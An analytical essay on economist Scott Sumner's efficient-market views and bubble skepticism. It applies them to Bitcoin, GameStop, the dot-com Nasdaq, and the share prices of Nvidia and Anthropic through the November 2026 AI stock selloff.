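# Scott Sumner on what AI stock prices reveal about expectations

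## Sumner's version of the efficient market hypothesis

Scott Sumner is an American monetary economist who trained at the University of Chicago and taught at Bentley University in Massachusetts. He has written the blog The Money Illusion since early 2009, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that people know him best for it when introducing him in Conversations with Tyler's *Scott Sumner on Monetary Rules, Blooming Late, and the Death of Cinema*. As a market monetarist, he thinks a central bank should aim for steady growth in nominal GDP (NGDP), the economy's total spending not adjusted for inflation, and should take its forecasts from markets. He also treats asset prices as the best available summary of what anyone knows about the future, and he denies that "bubble" is a useful idea. If he is right, the share prices of AI companies are a forecast that deserves more weight than any pundit's,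 though how much more depends on what he means by an efficient market.

### Prices, present value and bubbles

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that asset prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably earn more than the normal return for the risk taken. By the time an investor reads good news about a company, other investors have already bid up its shares. The advice that follows is to buy an index fund, which holds all the shares in some broad list, and leave it alone. Sumner wrote on Econlib in January 2018 that he had invested his retirement savings in much the same way, and that they had done very well.

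In the textbook account, the information concerns a company's future payments to its owners. The present value of those payments is what they are worth today, after discounting for time and risk. At a discount rate of 10% (the yearly return that investors require), $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. If a dividend D grows at a steady rate g forever and investors require a return r, the share is worth D(1 + g)/(r − g). A $2 dividend growing at 4% and discounted at 8% makes a share worth $52. If expected growth rises to 5%, the share is worth $70, so a small change in expected growth can justify a large change in price.

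A price can also be right when buyers set it and wrong afterwards. Less Antman, a financial adviser commenting under a 2009 post by the economist Arnold Kling on Econlib, gave the example of a sealed box with an equal chance of holding $10 or $30. The box sells for $20, which is the correct price while it is closed, even though the price will move to $10 or $30 once somebody opens it.

This is why Sumner calls a price a "bubble" only if it was irrationally high when it was set. In a February 2016 exchange on Econlib, he guessed that 99.999% of prices prove wrong in hindsight, so the word would be meaningless if it meant only "wrong afterwards". He also requires that an outside observer be able to recognise the bubble at the time, a condition that many people who use the word would not accept.

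### The pragmatic test

That condition comes from his philosophy. Sumner's favourite philosopher is the American pragmatist Richard Rorty, and in TheMoneyIllusion's *Richard Rorty and the efficient markets debate* (March 2009) he adapted a pragmatist maxim to say that a dispute with no practical implications has none for economic theory either. Suppose one economist says in hindsight that rational investors made a big mistake in the technology boom, and another says that the investors were irrational. Sumner thinks the disagreement matters only if the second economist can use the claim of irrationality, and he sees only two possible uses, beating an index fund and telling regulators when to step in.

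Sumner made the point most bluntly in *Chesterton's Fence and stock prices*, a January 2021 post on TheMoneyIllusion, when shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops, had risen more than tenfold in about two weeks. He told readers who disagreed with him not to argue but to short a stock they thought overvalued (borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back later at a lower price), buy one they thought undervalued, or else agree that markets are efficient. In the comments he asked whether mutual funds that invest on the belief that bubbles exist do better than other funds. If they don't, he wrote, the concept of a bubble is useless.

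Sumner had already sketched such a fund on Econlib (2015). It would bet against everything that looked absurdly expensive and buy everything that looked absurdly cheap, across shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and dozens of countries. This diversification is his answer to the warning that markets can stay irrational for longer than a trader can stay solvent. Making hundreds of unrelated bets should protect the fund from the ruin that a single bet made too early can cause.

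The economist David Glasner, in Uneasy Money's *Scott Sumner Defends EMH* (2015), thought this was a very good point but not a conclusive one, since Sumner was only conjecturing that the fund would fail. There is a little evidence on Sumner's side, but it comes from one hypothetical portfolio over a short period. Rekenthaler, in *Why buying bubbles isn't always a bad idea*, describes how a fund manager, Paul McNamara, built the portfolio in 2017 from widely derided assets, including Tesla, Netflix and a bitcoin fund. It rose 80% over the rest of that year and then fell 23%, leaving it up 39% overall.

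### Why most speculative assets should collapse

Sumner argues that an efficient market should produce one hyped asset after another that becomes worthless. These failures therefore don't show, as people conclude, that the earlier prices were irrational.

Suppose an investor spreads money equally over many speculative assets, and a fraction p of them rise R-fold while the rest go to zero. The portfolio multiplies by p × R. In an efficient market that should equal G, the multiple that a normal investment of similar risk earns over the same years, so p = G/R. If winners rise a thousandfold and a normal investment doubles, which takes ten years at about 7% a year, then p is 0.2%, and 998 out of a thousand such assets should fail.

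| Share of winners | Rise of each winner | Portfolio multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| 0.2% | 1,000-fold | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 1 |
| 2% | 80-fold | 1.6 |

Sumner's own figures are looser than the formula. In the GameStop post he said that 99% of Bitcoin-like investments should collapse, but if the remaining 1% rise a thousandfold, the whole portfolio gains tenfold. Over a decade that is about 26% a year, which would mean that the assets had been far too cheap. He then erred in the other direction by saying that one Bitcoin allows for 999 collapses in a world without bubbles, since one such winner in a thousand only returns the original stake. He came closest to a normal return in TheMoneyIllusion's *One by one, the anti-EMH arguments collapse* (May 2017), where one asset in 50 goes from $30 to $2,400 and the investor ends up 60% ahead.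 These errors don't undermine his main point that a share can be very likely to fall and still be a fair buy.

In 2013, with Bitcoin at $30, Cowen wrote, "With apologies to Scott Sumner, I say Bitcoin is a bubble." Ten years later it was near $30,000, and Sumner answered on Econlib with a thought experiment, "99 Lead Balloons". In it, Cowen names a new bubble every month for 99 months and is right every time, with each asset quickly going to zero. Sumner said Cowen would win the argument but shouldn't. An investor who put $30 into each of the 99 duds and $30 into Bitcoin would have turned $3,000 into nearly $30,000, and anyone who heeded all 100 of Cowen's warnings would have missed that gain.

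A reader of Sumner's *Bubbles don't exist* (2023) objected that Cowen could have done even better by shorting his bubbles. But shorting $30 of each asset earns $2,970 on the 99 failures and loses about $29,970 on Bitcoin, a net loss of about $27,000. Sumner once forgot this himself. Defending his imaginary fund during the GameStop affair, he said that a fund shorting hundreds of overpriced stocks should win most of its bets, but by his own reasoning it could do so and still go broke.

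The argument is weakest in its choice of assets. Another commenter, Rajat, pointed out that nobody knows beforehand which assets will rise a thousandfold. Sumner agreed that his example works best if the 99 failures were as speculative as Bitcoin, and said that 99 successful shorts in a row on companies like GE, Ford and Boeing would really impress him. Bitcoin was also chosen for the argument because its price had already soared. The arithmetic proves that pricing can be efficient even when most such assets fail, but it can't prove that the pricing was efficient. Sumner's claim that Bitcoin counts as a thousand data points against bubble theories goes too far, because Bitcoin is a single draw from a distribution whose average return depends almost entirely on rare draws.

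### Technology stocks in 1999 and 2000

The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American index, is a harder case for Sumner because the whole index fell, not only the unlucky companies in it. It peaked at about 5,040 in 2000 and was near 1,100 in October 2002.

Sumner defends the hypothesis most fully in *Was the 1999-2000 tech "bubble" a bubble?*, a July 2018 post on TheMoneyIllusion. He sets the peak aside because it lasted only a few days and the top of any price series looks too high afterwards. The index traded between 3,000 and 4,000 for most of the boom, and by 2018 it was roughly twice as high. But doubling in 18 years is a return of only about 4% a year before dividends, and Treasury bonds had been paying over 6%.

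His answer is that bond buyers in 2000 probably expected NGDP, or total spending, to grow by about 5.5% a year. It grew far more slowly, which held back company profits and lowered interest rates. The fall in rates gave bondholders a windfall. Sumner thinks that if growth had matched expectations, the Nasdaq would have been near 10,000 by 2018, and someone who bought at 3,500 would have roughly tripled their money, plus dividends. Given that expected growth, 3,500 was a rational price. He adds that people in 2000 mocked the idea that internet companies would come to dominate the economy, and that the largest of them now dominate the stock market.

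Even Sumner's own numbers barely support his case. Tripling in 18 years is a little over 6% a year, about what the safe bond paid, so dividends were the only reward for the extra risk. Sumner concedes that this would have been below the historical average, and suggests that investors had realized shares were too cheap for most of the twentieth century. A commenter, mpowell, found it ironic that a defender of efficient markets would say shares had been too cheap for so long.

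Another commenter, dlr, gave return figures that are harder to answer. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2017, the Nasdaq earned about 1.5% a year after inflation. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, earned 5.5% over the same period, with the same NGDP growth, which left its investors with twice the purchasing power of Nasdaq investors. The timing doesn't fit slow NGDP growth either. A fund tracking the biggest Nasdaq companies lost about 9% a year in real terms up to the end of 2007, while NGDP growth was fairly normal, and then made 11.3% a year over the next decade, when NGDP growth was slow. Sumner had replied to dlr's first comment that Treasury bills earned about nothing after inflation over the period, so poor returns on riskier assets were no surprise. That does not explain the gap between the two share indexes. Slow NGDP growth accounts for some of the Nasdaq's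 poor returns, but probably not most of them.

Later prices fit Sumner's view better. By January 2021 the Nasdaq was above 13,000, four times a typical 1999 price. But the economist Robert Murphy had already objected to this kind of evidence in a 2015 comment at Econlib. He argued that over a long enough period, the yearly returns from a peak and from the following trough converge, so hardly any price looks absurd. Sumner replied that a true bubble should look overpriced over any period.

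### How his view hardened

In 2009 Sumner conceded much more. In his March post on Rorty, he wrote that Nasdaq valuations looked far too high at the 2000 peak and that the housing boom was perhaps partly irrational. A month later, under Kling's post, he listed housing in 2006 among the events that looked to him like market inefficiency, and called the 1987 crash perhaps the best argument he had ever seen against the EMH. In a passage that Rajiv Sethi quoted in *On Efficient Markets and Cognitive Illusions* (2010), he granted that The Economist had been right about both the Nasdaq and housing bubbles.

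The 1987 crash troubled Sumner because American shares lost more than 20% on a single day, 19 October, without any news that could justify it. He does not call it a bubble. He noted in Econlib in 2015 that a buyer at the 1987 peak had since earned 9.3% a year and a buyer at the trough 10.8%. Even with 28 years of hindsight, he could not say which price was wrong, though at least one of them was. He still counted 1987 against the EMH in 2017 and again in January 2018, when he added that the EMH also does a poor job of explaining the Nasdaq's fall. He wrote that economists should keep quiet and admit their ignorance about such puzzles instead of inventing bubble theories.

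Sumner's views on housing and technology changed. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Kevin Erdmann was right* (2022), he said Erdmann's two books offered a great deal of evidence against the housing bubble. By August 2023 he was saying flatly that prices had been rational in both 1999 and 2006, and in TheMoneyIllusion's *About that 2017 Tesla bubble* (2024) he ridiculed a Bloomberg article for likening Nvidia's rise to Tesla's "mania" of 2017.

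The evidence supports some of this. In 2015 he said that he did not expect the Nasdaq to reach 10,000, but that if it did, the old peak of 5,000 might begin to seem plausible. The Nasdaq did later reach 10,000. But a recovery, like a collapse, may reflect later news, so rising prices no more prove that buyers were rational than falling prices prove that they were irrational. His July 2018 statement, "I can't prove the tech bubble was not a bubble", fits the record better than his later verdict.

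### Unpredictable prices and correct prices

A commenter on the GameStop post, anon85, distinguished two claims that are usually both called the EMH: that nobody can predict whether a share will rise or fall, and that its price equals the present value of expected dividends. The first can be true without the second. People pay for gold and baseball cards, which yield no dividends, and nobody can predict those prices either. Glasner makes a related objection. John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a casino, and to a beauty contest in which judges try to guess one another's choices, and prices in such a market would also be hard to predict.

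Sumner told anon85 that only the first claim is important, and that owners might get some value from GameStop other than dividends. He replied to Glasner that expectations do affect outcomes but don't change for no reason, and that the EMH holds as long as expectations are rational. Glasner asked whether that argument was circular. The reply to anon85 considerably weakens the case for reading forecasts out of share prices, because a share price need not be an estimate of future profits even if nobody can beat the market. But in 2023 Sumner said that what people will pay depends mostly on expected cash flows, and a forecast from share prices has to rest on this weaker claim.

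GameStop shows how the two claims can come apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, explained in the comments that short sellers had borrowed and sold so much of the stock that a crowd of small investors was trying to engineer a short squeeze, holding on to their shares so that the short sellers would have to buy back at almost any price. No reasonable version of the EMH, he said, requires such a price to reflect fundamentals. Sumner told him that this was much better than his own post, and "I think you are correct". (Anon85 was not persuaded, since several hedge funds had already closed their positions and the price had gone on rising.)

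This concession weakens the three-way test. One trader in the thread put the cost of borrowing GameStop shares at 50% a year. Another reported that when the stock stood at $140, a contract paying out if it fell below $100 within a year cost $70, so the stock had to fall below $30 before the buyer made a profit. Someone could be quite sure that GameStop was overpriced, find every bet against it too expensive, and still have no reason to agree that the price was right.

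### Absurdity and refutation

Murphy made a similar complaint in the Mises Daily article *Following the Efficient-Markets Hypothesis into Absurdity*. Sumner had defended the Federal Reserve's plan to buy $600 billion of bonds, arguing that its expected loss was about zero because bond prices already allowed for a recovery. Murphy answered that, by this reasoning, the Fed could not lose money even if it tried. He objected that the Fed buys for reasons other than profit and moves the price by buying, yet Sumner would call the price correct both before and after. Murphy also imagined a trader with a newspaper from the future, who might push a $1 share that is bound for $1,000 up to only $50 before his savings ran out. Real traders also have limited funds, so their knowledge can move a price only so far. Murphy expected Sumner to say that other investors would offset the Fed's purchases. That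 works where they have the funds and can easily take the other side, as in government bonds, but much less well in a stock like GameStop.

Murphy's larger charge was that the theory is a tautology that no fact could overturn. He repeated it in Consulting by RPM's *Heads EMH Wins, Tails Its Opponents Lose* (2012), and a reader called Tacticus raised it again in 2021, arguing that whenever a price moves, a believer can say that new information has arrived. Sumner replies that the EMH implies that prices follow a random walk, that they respond to news at once, and that index funds beat managed ones, any of which could have turned out false. In TheMoneyIllusion's *There’s only one way to test the EMH*, he concluded that it passes the tests, "sort of". He discounts most of the academic evidence of market anomalies as data mining, and in 2017 he pointed to a study by Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu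 Zhang, who re-examined 447 reported anomalies and found 64% of them statistically insignificant. He would change his mind if bubble-based funds consistently beat index funds.

So the theory can be refuted, but the standard is demanding. One investor's success does not count. John Paulson made a fortune betting against housing, and Sumner attributes it to luck because Paulson did poorly after 2008. He compares the records of the investors Jim Simons and Cliff Asness to the 12 hands of blackjack he won on his first visit to a casino. In *The EMH; reply to my critics*, he complains in turn that many opponents will count any result as a defeat for the theory. But a critic he quotes there points out a real flaw in his standard. The blogger behind Calculated Risk identified the housing bubble because he knew that industry well, and nobody should expect him to spot the next bubble in oil or Beanie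 Babies. If one bubble in five can be spotted, each time by a different specialist, there might never be a fund with a winning record, and Sumner's test would then give the same result as if nobody could spot any.

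## What AI share prices imply about expected profits

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run AI models, was worth a little over $2 trillion in early March 2024. Sumner ridiculed Bloomberg at the time for comparing it to the carmaker Tesla. On TheMoneyIllusion, he wondered if the article was a spoof and sarcastically mourned for everyone who had bought Tesla shares in 2017. A commenter, Ken P, added that Tesla's car sales had since risen 18-fold.

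The economist Jason Furman has told the same story against himself. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, published a conversation in which Furman recalled calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year and was worth more than Ford or General Motors. The shares have since risen about 2,000%, and Furman said that no later collapse could prove him right. (They would have to fall about 95% just to get back to where they were.)

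By Sumner's own reasoning, though, Tesla's later success can't prove that its 2017 price was rational, let alone Nvidia's price in 2024. He gave no estimate of what Nvidia should be worth, so readers have to infer from his general position how he would answer critics of its price. One clue is in the comments, where somebody complained that his argument was circular. Sumner asked whether the commenter would rather call anything that goes up and then down a bubble, a definition he attributed to the economist Noah Smith. Nvidia met that definition in November 2026, after losing almost half its value in under seven weeks. Sumner's own definition depends on whether buyers in 2023 and 2024 had good reason to pay what they did.

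### The profits behind the price

Nvidia's market capitalisation (its share price times the number of shares) rose in jumps. The shares gained 24% on 25 May 2023, after the company forecast much higher sales than analysts had expected. On 22 February 2024 Nvidia added $277 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company at the time, and on 31 July it beat that record by adding about $330 billion. Its net income also rose, from $29.8 billion in one financial year to $72.9 billion in the next, which ended in January 2025, according to BSIC, the student investment club of Bocconi University in Milan.

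The profit expectation implied by a share price is the future profit that would make that price fair. If investors require a return of 9% a year and receive no payouts, a company worth $3 trillion, as Nvidia was in June 2024, must be worth $3 trillion × 1.09¹⁰, or about $7.1 trillion, in ten years. If investors then pay 20 times yearly earnings for it, it must be earning about $355 billion a year. The table shows the same calculation for other dates, with Nvidia's profit at the time taken as four times its latest quarterly profit.

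| Date | Market capitalisation | Yearly profit at the time | Yearly profit needed ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $1 trillion | $8 billion | $118 billion |
| March 2024 | $2 trillion | $49 billion | $237 billion |
| June 2024 | $3 trillion | $60 billion | $355 billion |
| October 2025 | $5 trillion | $128 billion | $592 billion |

The last column is sensitive to the assumptions. If investors in the $3 trillion company required a 12% annual return instead of 9%, it would need profits of $466 billion. If they were willing to pay 30 times earnings in ten years, it would need $237 billion. Payouts to shareholders also lower the required profit. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter of 2026. A payout of 3% a year would cut the $355 billion to about $269 billion. Two people can therefore look at the same share price and disagree by a factor of two about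 the profits investors expect.

Even so, Nvidia's later profits make the early prices look modest. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it earned $65.3 billion, or $261 billion at a yearly rate. That is already more than the profits that the $1 trillion and $2 trillion prices required by 2033 and 2034. It is about three-quarters of what the $3 trillion price required, and less than half of what the $5 trillion price did. These comparisons assume that the profits will last and that the accounts are right. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an item on a news-summary site, mentions an accounting investigation of Nvidia by the SEC, the American securities regulator.

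Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, has noted that 19 years passed between Microsoft first reaching a market value of $500 billion and Apple first reaching $1 trillion, while Nvidia reached $5 trillion only seven years after that. In June 2023, a careful outsider could easily have expected Nvidia to earn less than its share price implied. Damodaran assumed that the AI chip market would grow to about $350 billion a year within a decade and that Nvidia would keep 60% of it. On those assumptions he valued a share at about $240, when it was trading above $400. To justify the market price, a buyer had to expect a bigger market, a larger share of it for Nvidia or higher profit margins.

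Damodaran's assumptions implied that Nvidia would sell about $210 billion of AI chips a year by 2033. By the autumn of 2026 its data-centre business was selling $430 billion a year, though this includes networking equipment as well as chips. The buyers of Nvidia shares, whom he thought too optimistic, had been closer to the truth. This is one case in Sumner's favour, and Damodaran had based his estimate on calculations rather than a hunch.

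Large profits for one company are also compatible with fairly ordinary economic growth. In *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, Sumner (2026) approvingly cited economist Basil Halperin's view that AI companies could make a lot of money without explosive economic growth.

### Averages and long shots

A share price is roughly a probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, so $355 billion shouldn't be read as the profit that investors think most likely. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth $1.25 trillion, both in today's money. Its fair price is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.25, which is again $3 trillion. Yet the most likely outcome is that a buyer at that price loses 58%. This is Sumner's point about Bitcoin and its failed rivals, applied to a single company.

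Many warnings about AI shares can therefore be true even if the shares are fairly priced. Colvin (2024) cautioned in *Nvidia's stock performance has been 'staggering.'* that recent buyers were taking a far greater risk than they realised. He may well have been right, but a risky share is overpriced only if the possible gains are too small or too unlikely to make up for the possible losses.

Furman made the same argument about Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He said that investors would not need a very high probability of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation. Anthropic went public a week later, on 19 November 2026. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Anthropic's shares slid the next day as investors sold technology stocks of all kinds.

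When a company's value depends heavily on an unlikely outcome, a small change in how likely investors think it is can change the share price a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic would be worth $10 trillion in a good future and $0.5 trillion otherwise. Raising the chance of the good future from 11% to 18% would raise the company's fair price from about $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion. But nobody could check which probability was reasonable, and people could use the same argument to justify almost any price by assuming a large enough payoff.

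### How rational investors could produce a boom and bust

Uncertainty about growth can also raise a share's price by itself. A share that will pay a $1 dividend next year, with a required return of 9% and expected dividend growth of 5% a year forever, is worth $25. If investors instead think growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the share is worth $33.33, the average of $16.67 at 3% growth and $50 at 7%. Expected growth is still 5%, but the price is a third higher because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. Once investors learn which growth rate is correct, the price will fall or rise by half.

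The finance economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this effect in 2006 to argue that the Nasdaq's valuation in the late 1990s might have been rational. Their *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) presents a model in which a successful new technology produces a boom and then a bust even though investors are rational.

At first, companies try the technology on a small scale, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Its failure would barely affect most people's incomes, so investors demand little extra return for bearing the risk. If early results are good, investors expect higher profits and bid up the shares. But the same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that is likely, uncertainty about the technology becomes uncertainty about everybody's income, and investors can no longer avoid it by diversifying. They require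 a higher return, which lowers the present value of any given profits. Higher expected profits outweigh this effect early in the boom but not later, when shares fall in both new and old industries.

The effect can be large. If investors in the $3 trillion company above required an annual return of 11% instead of 9%, and still expected it to be worth $7.1 trillion in ten years, they would pay only $2.5 trillion today.

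Investors in the model can't predict the bust, because they don't know in advance whether the economy will adopt the technology. The pattern appears only in hindsight, among the technologies that succeeded, which are the ones historians study. Pástor and Veronesi found it in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000.

This gives Sumner a reason why technology shares might fall further than others even while the technology is succeeding, which he lacked when he defended the 1999 Nasdaq. It is less useful for explaining any particular crash, because nobody can observe the required return directly. When a price falls while profits are rising, a believer in efficient markets can say that the required return rose, and a sceptic can say that buyers realised the shares were overpriced.

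### The falls of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia lost 17% of its value on 27 January 2025, nearly $600 billion, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had released a model close to the best American ones and reported a very low training cost, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. The timing fits poorly with the claim that prices respond to news at once, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure, for an earlier model, in December and had released the new model a week before the fall. A defender of the efficient market hypothesis could answer that the real news was DeepSeek's app reaching the top of Apple's download chart that weekend, but this sounds like an after-the-fact explanation.

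The fear was premature in any case. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion in October. Outside the Beltway's *The Coming AI Bubble* quotes David Kotok, an investment adviser, as saying that this was justified "only if margins and profits continue on the current trajectory" or improve. Margins and profits improved over the following year, and the shares set another record in October 2026.

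AI share prices then collapsed. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described the 5 November rout in companies tied to building AI data centres as a wipeout. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (2026) put Nvidia's one-day drop at 9.26%. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, ranked the following days as worse than the DeepSeek crash. He pointed to a board investigation into Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure.

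On 17 November Nvidia announced that its revenue and profit had both roughly doubled in a year, and it forecast higher revenue for the next quarter. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) noted that these were the company's first results since Huang stepped down as chief executive. Three days later the shares fell another 14%. Bomey showed that Nvidia had fallen 47.5% since 6 October, while the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 11.6%.

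This crash is less of a puzzle for Sumner than the one in 1987, because there was plenty of bad news. It is harder to say whether there was enough to halve the company's value. In the dividend formula, a price halves when the gap between the required return and expected growth widens from two percentage points to four. A slightly worse outlook and a slightly higher discount rate could together widen the gap that much. But the formula could explain a fall of 20% or 70% just as easily.

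### The bubble verdicts

In February 2024 Rob Arnott, the founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates, told Fortune (2024) that Nvidia's rise was another "big market delusion", like dot-com shares in 1999 and electric vehicles in 2021. He argued that investors wrongly assume the first company to lead a new technology will keep leading it. Research Affiliates was more cautious in an article written when Nvidia sold for 110 times its earnings. The firm acknowledged that Nvidia's profits had grown 32-fold since 2000, but said the price "may be a bubble", as with Cisco and Qualcomm in the dot-com years.

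Cisco, which makes networking equipment, is a good example of Arnott's point. Its business kept growing after 2000, but its shares did not regain their peak until December 2025. So it isn't enough to reply, as Fortune (2024) did when comparing Nvidia with Tesla, that Nvidia was making massive profits while many dot-com companies were losing money.

In the comments on Econlib's *Bitcoin is not a bubble*, Sumner said in December 2018 that people who call an asset a bubble are in effect predicting very low average returns from then on. By that test, Arnott's warning did badly for a long time, since Nvidia's market value rose from about $2 trillion to more than $5 trillion. The warning may still have been wrong after the crash. The October 2026 record must have been above $5 trillion, so if the 47.5% fall began near it, Nvidia was still worth at least $2.6 trillion, a gain of 30% or more since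 early 2024. However, an index fund also gained a good deal over those years, and Arnott looked much less wrong in late November 2026 than he had in October.

Jeremy Grantham's verdict is about the whole American stock market. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, which prices seldom reach. His firm, GMO, studied more than 300 such episodes and found only a few in which the world had really changed and the high price was justified. The definition meets one of Sumner's conditions, because an outsider can use it to recognise a bubble while it is happening. GMO's finding is also closer than most claims about bubbles to the evidence Sumner asks for, since investors should be able to profit from a pattern that held in nearly 300 cases.

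Grantham says that American shares have long been in bubble territory and that the bubble will burst "sooner or later". An investor who sold at the first signal could have missed years of gains even if Grantham eventually proved right. Sumner would presumably ask whether a fund that followed the rule had beaten an index fund over the whole period, including the years it spent out of the market.

Paul Krugman was more hesitant. His earlier post, *Warning*, called an AI bubble only his "personal guess". *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman 2026), written three days after Nvidia's 14% fall, endorsed the idea but said he was less confident than he had been about housing in 2005. He relied on the Buffett indicator, the total value of American shares divided by GDP, which by the end of September was well above its dot-com peak. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for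 most of the recent rise.

The indicator is a poor trading signal. It first passed its dot-com peak around 2020, and anyone who sold then missed most of a long boom. It also divides the value of future profits by present income, so it ought to be high if investors have good reason to expect profits to grow. Krugman accepts this, and grants for the sake of argument that AI will raise profits greatly. His better objection is that the leading AI companies may not earn those profits, because cheap Chinese models can now do most of what the best American ones can. Furman made a similar point, that customers can switch between chatbots with almost no trouble.

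This objection applies even to Nvidia, which is already collecting the profits. Data centres bring in about 93% of its revenue, and the companies that build them will stop buying chips if they can't make money from AI. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman that he and Ryan Cummings had found a large gap between what these companies were spending and any plausible forecast of their earnings. If they are right, part of Nvidia's profit comes from spending that its customers will later have to report as losses. This seems to be the best argument that AI shares were too expensive, and Nvidia's record results don't weaken it.

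Sumner would probably respond that every large investor has also heard this argument and that the price already allows for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects to profit from the argument by selling AI shares, but it assumes that investors weighed the argument correctly, which the critics dispute.

The economists' own investments are closer to Sumner's pragmatic test. Bernstein had partly moved out of AI shares and no longer held SpaceX. Furman's approach fits Sumner's view closely. He changes his mind from day to day about whether there is a bubble, but keeps nearly all his money in a global stock fund. He said that he was too humble to act on his own analysis, and that by holding the fund he was implicitly saying there was no bubble.

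### Judging the 2024 price by what came next

Dean Baker, another economist, fared better with his March 2026 CounterPunch article, *When Does the AI Bubble Burst?* He wrote that it was very hard to tell a story in which the prices of the big AI companies made sense. Nvidia was then worth $4.8 trillion. He also said he didn't know what might burst the bubble. Anyone who sold short on his advice would have had to hold their position through a new record high before making money in November.

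A crash is only weak evidence that the earlier prices were too high, because it can be likely even when the price is fair. The $3 trillion company with a one-in-five chance of being worth $10 trillion is fairly priced, and it collapses four times out of five. If the buyers are deluded and the true chance of success is one in twenty, the company is worth about $1.7 trillion, so they are paying nearly double, and it collapses 19 times out of 20.

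Someone who thinks these two stories equally likely should raise the probability of delusion only from 50% to 54% after a collapse. Long shots usually fail anyway, so a collapse is weak evidence of a bubble. Success is fairly good evidence that the buyers were not deluded, and should lower the probability of delusion from 50% to 20%.

Nvidia's profits up to October 2026 are therefore some evidence that the share prices of 2023 and early 2024 were justified. They are weaker evidence for the $3 trillion price, which is justified only if profits grow by about another third and stay at that level. The November crash is mostly evidence against the prices people paid in 2025 and 2026. It would also count against the earlier prices if it turned out to be the start of a long fall in Nvidia's profits, but a few weeks of share prices can't show whether it is.

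Choosing Nvidia also biases the test. People argue about its 2023 price because it became the most valuable company in the world, just as Sumner argues about Bitcoin because it soared. A fairer test would compare the average return on every AI-linked share that looked expensive in 2023, including those since forgotten, with that of an index fund. Even a hundred such shares would provide far fewer than a hundred separate tests, because AI shares in the same boom rise and fall together.

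## Market prices against pundits on transformative AI

Sumner (2026) does not expect AI to bring explosive growth, predicting in *July 2026 links* that "we will not see double-digit growth in real GDP". He thinks people overestimate what technology does to jobs and growth because they underestimate the size of the economy. He wrote that productivity can explode in software while vast parts of the economy barely move. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and doubles its output in a year adds five percentage points to growth. But its prices will probably fall as its output grows, so its share of spending may shrink and the next doubling may add less.

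Sumner doesn't dismiss AI. In the same post, he wrote that it might make the world change even faster over the next 11 years than over the last 11. In *The artificial macroeconomist*, he thought it likely that a superintelligence would surpass him in his own field. He expected only modest gains, however, because he thinks economists solved the basic framework of macroeconomics nearly 300 years ago. He compared this to tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence can't beat a competent human.

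Sumner has said less about AI risk. In July 2026 he doubted that philosophers and theologians could make AI systems more ethical. He believes that humans became more ethical through novels and other stories, and that AI systems would have to do the same. He added that this might fail because AI systems lack the emotional context, but that it was "probably our only hope". He did not give a probability of catastrophe.

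Sumner is much harder on forecasters. In Econlib's *99 lead balloons* (2023), he reminded readers that Bloomberg had forecast a 100% chance of recession within 12 months, and he promised to keep bringing up such forecasts. His own GDP prediction is also a pundit's forecast, so by his standard it should count for less than a market price.

### Two tests: 2008 and 2020

Sumner's preference for markets over experts owes a lot to one Federal Reserve meeting. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Fed left its interest rate at 2%. By Sumner's account, bond prices already implied that inflation would fall, and the Fed should have acted on them. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds is a rough measure of the inflation that investors expect. In *A long strange trip*, Sumner (2024) wrote that this meeting radicalised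 him and led him to start his blog. He quoted Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, who called the decision "certainly a mistake" in his memoir and blamed it partly on a lack of time.

This is good evidence for Sumner's view, though bond yields were a less reliable measure of expected inflation than they seem. In a panic, investors pay extra for bonds they can sell quickly, which lowers the yield on ordinary government bonds even if nobody has changed their mind about inflation. The question also suited a market unusually well, because some bonds pay out according to inflation and anyone who forecast it correctly could expect to profit within a few years.

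Trusting the market worked less well for Sumner in early 2020. On 5 February he wrote that the stock market seemed to disagree with the experts who expected a global pandemic. He had no strong opinion, but he kept his shares. The S&P 500 then fell by about a third between 19 February and 23 March. In April he wrote on Econlib, "I was wrong." He credited the "rationalists", an online community that includes Yudkowsky, with having been worried by mid-February. Another member, Wei Dai, made a lot of money by shorting the market.

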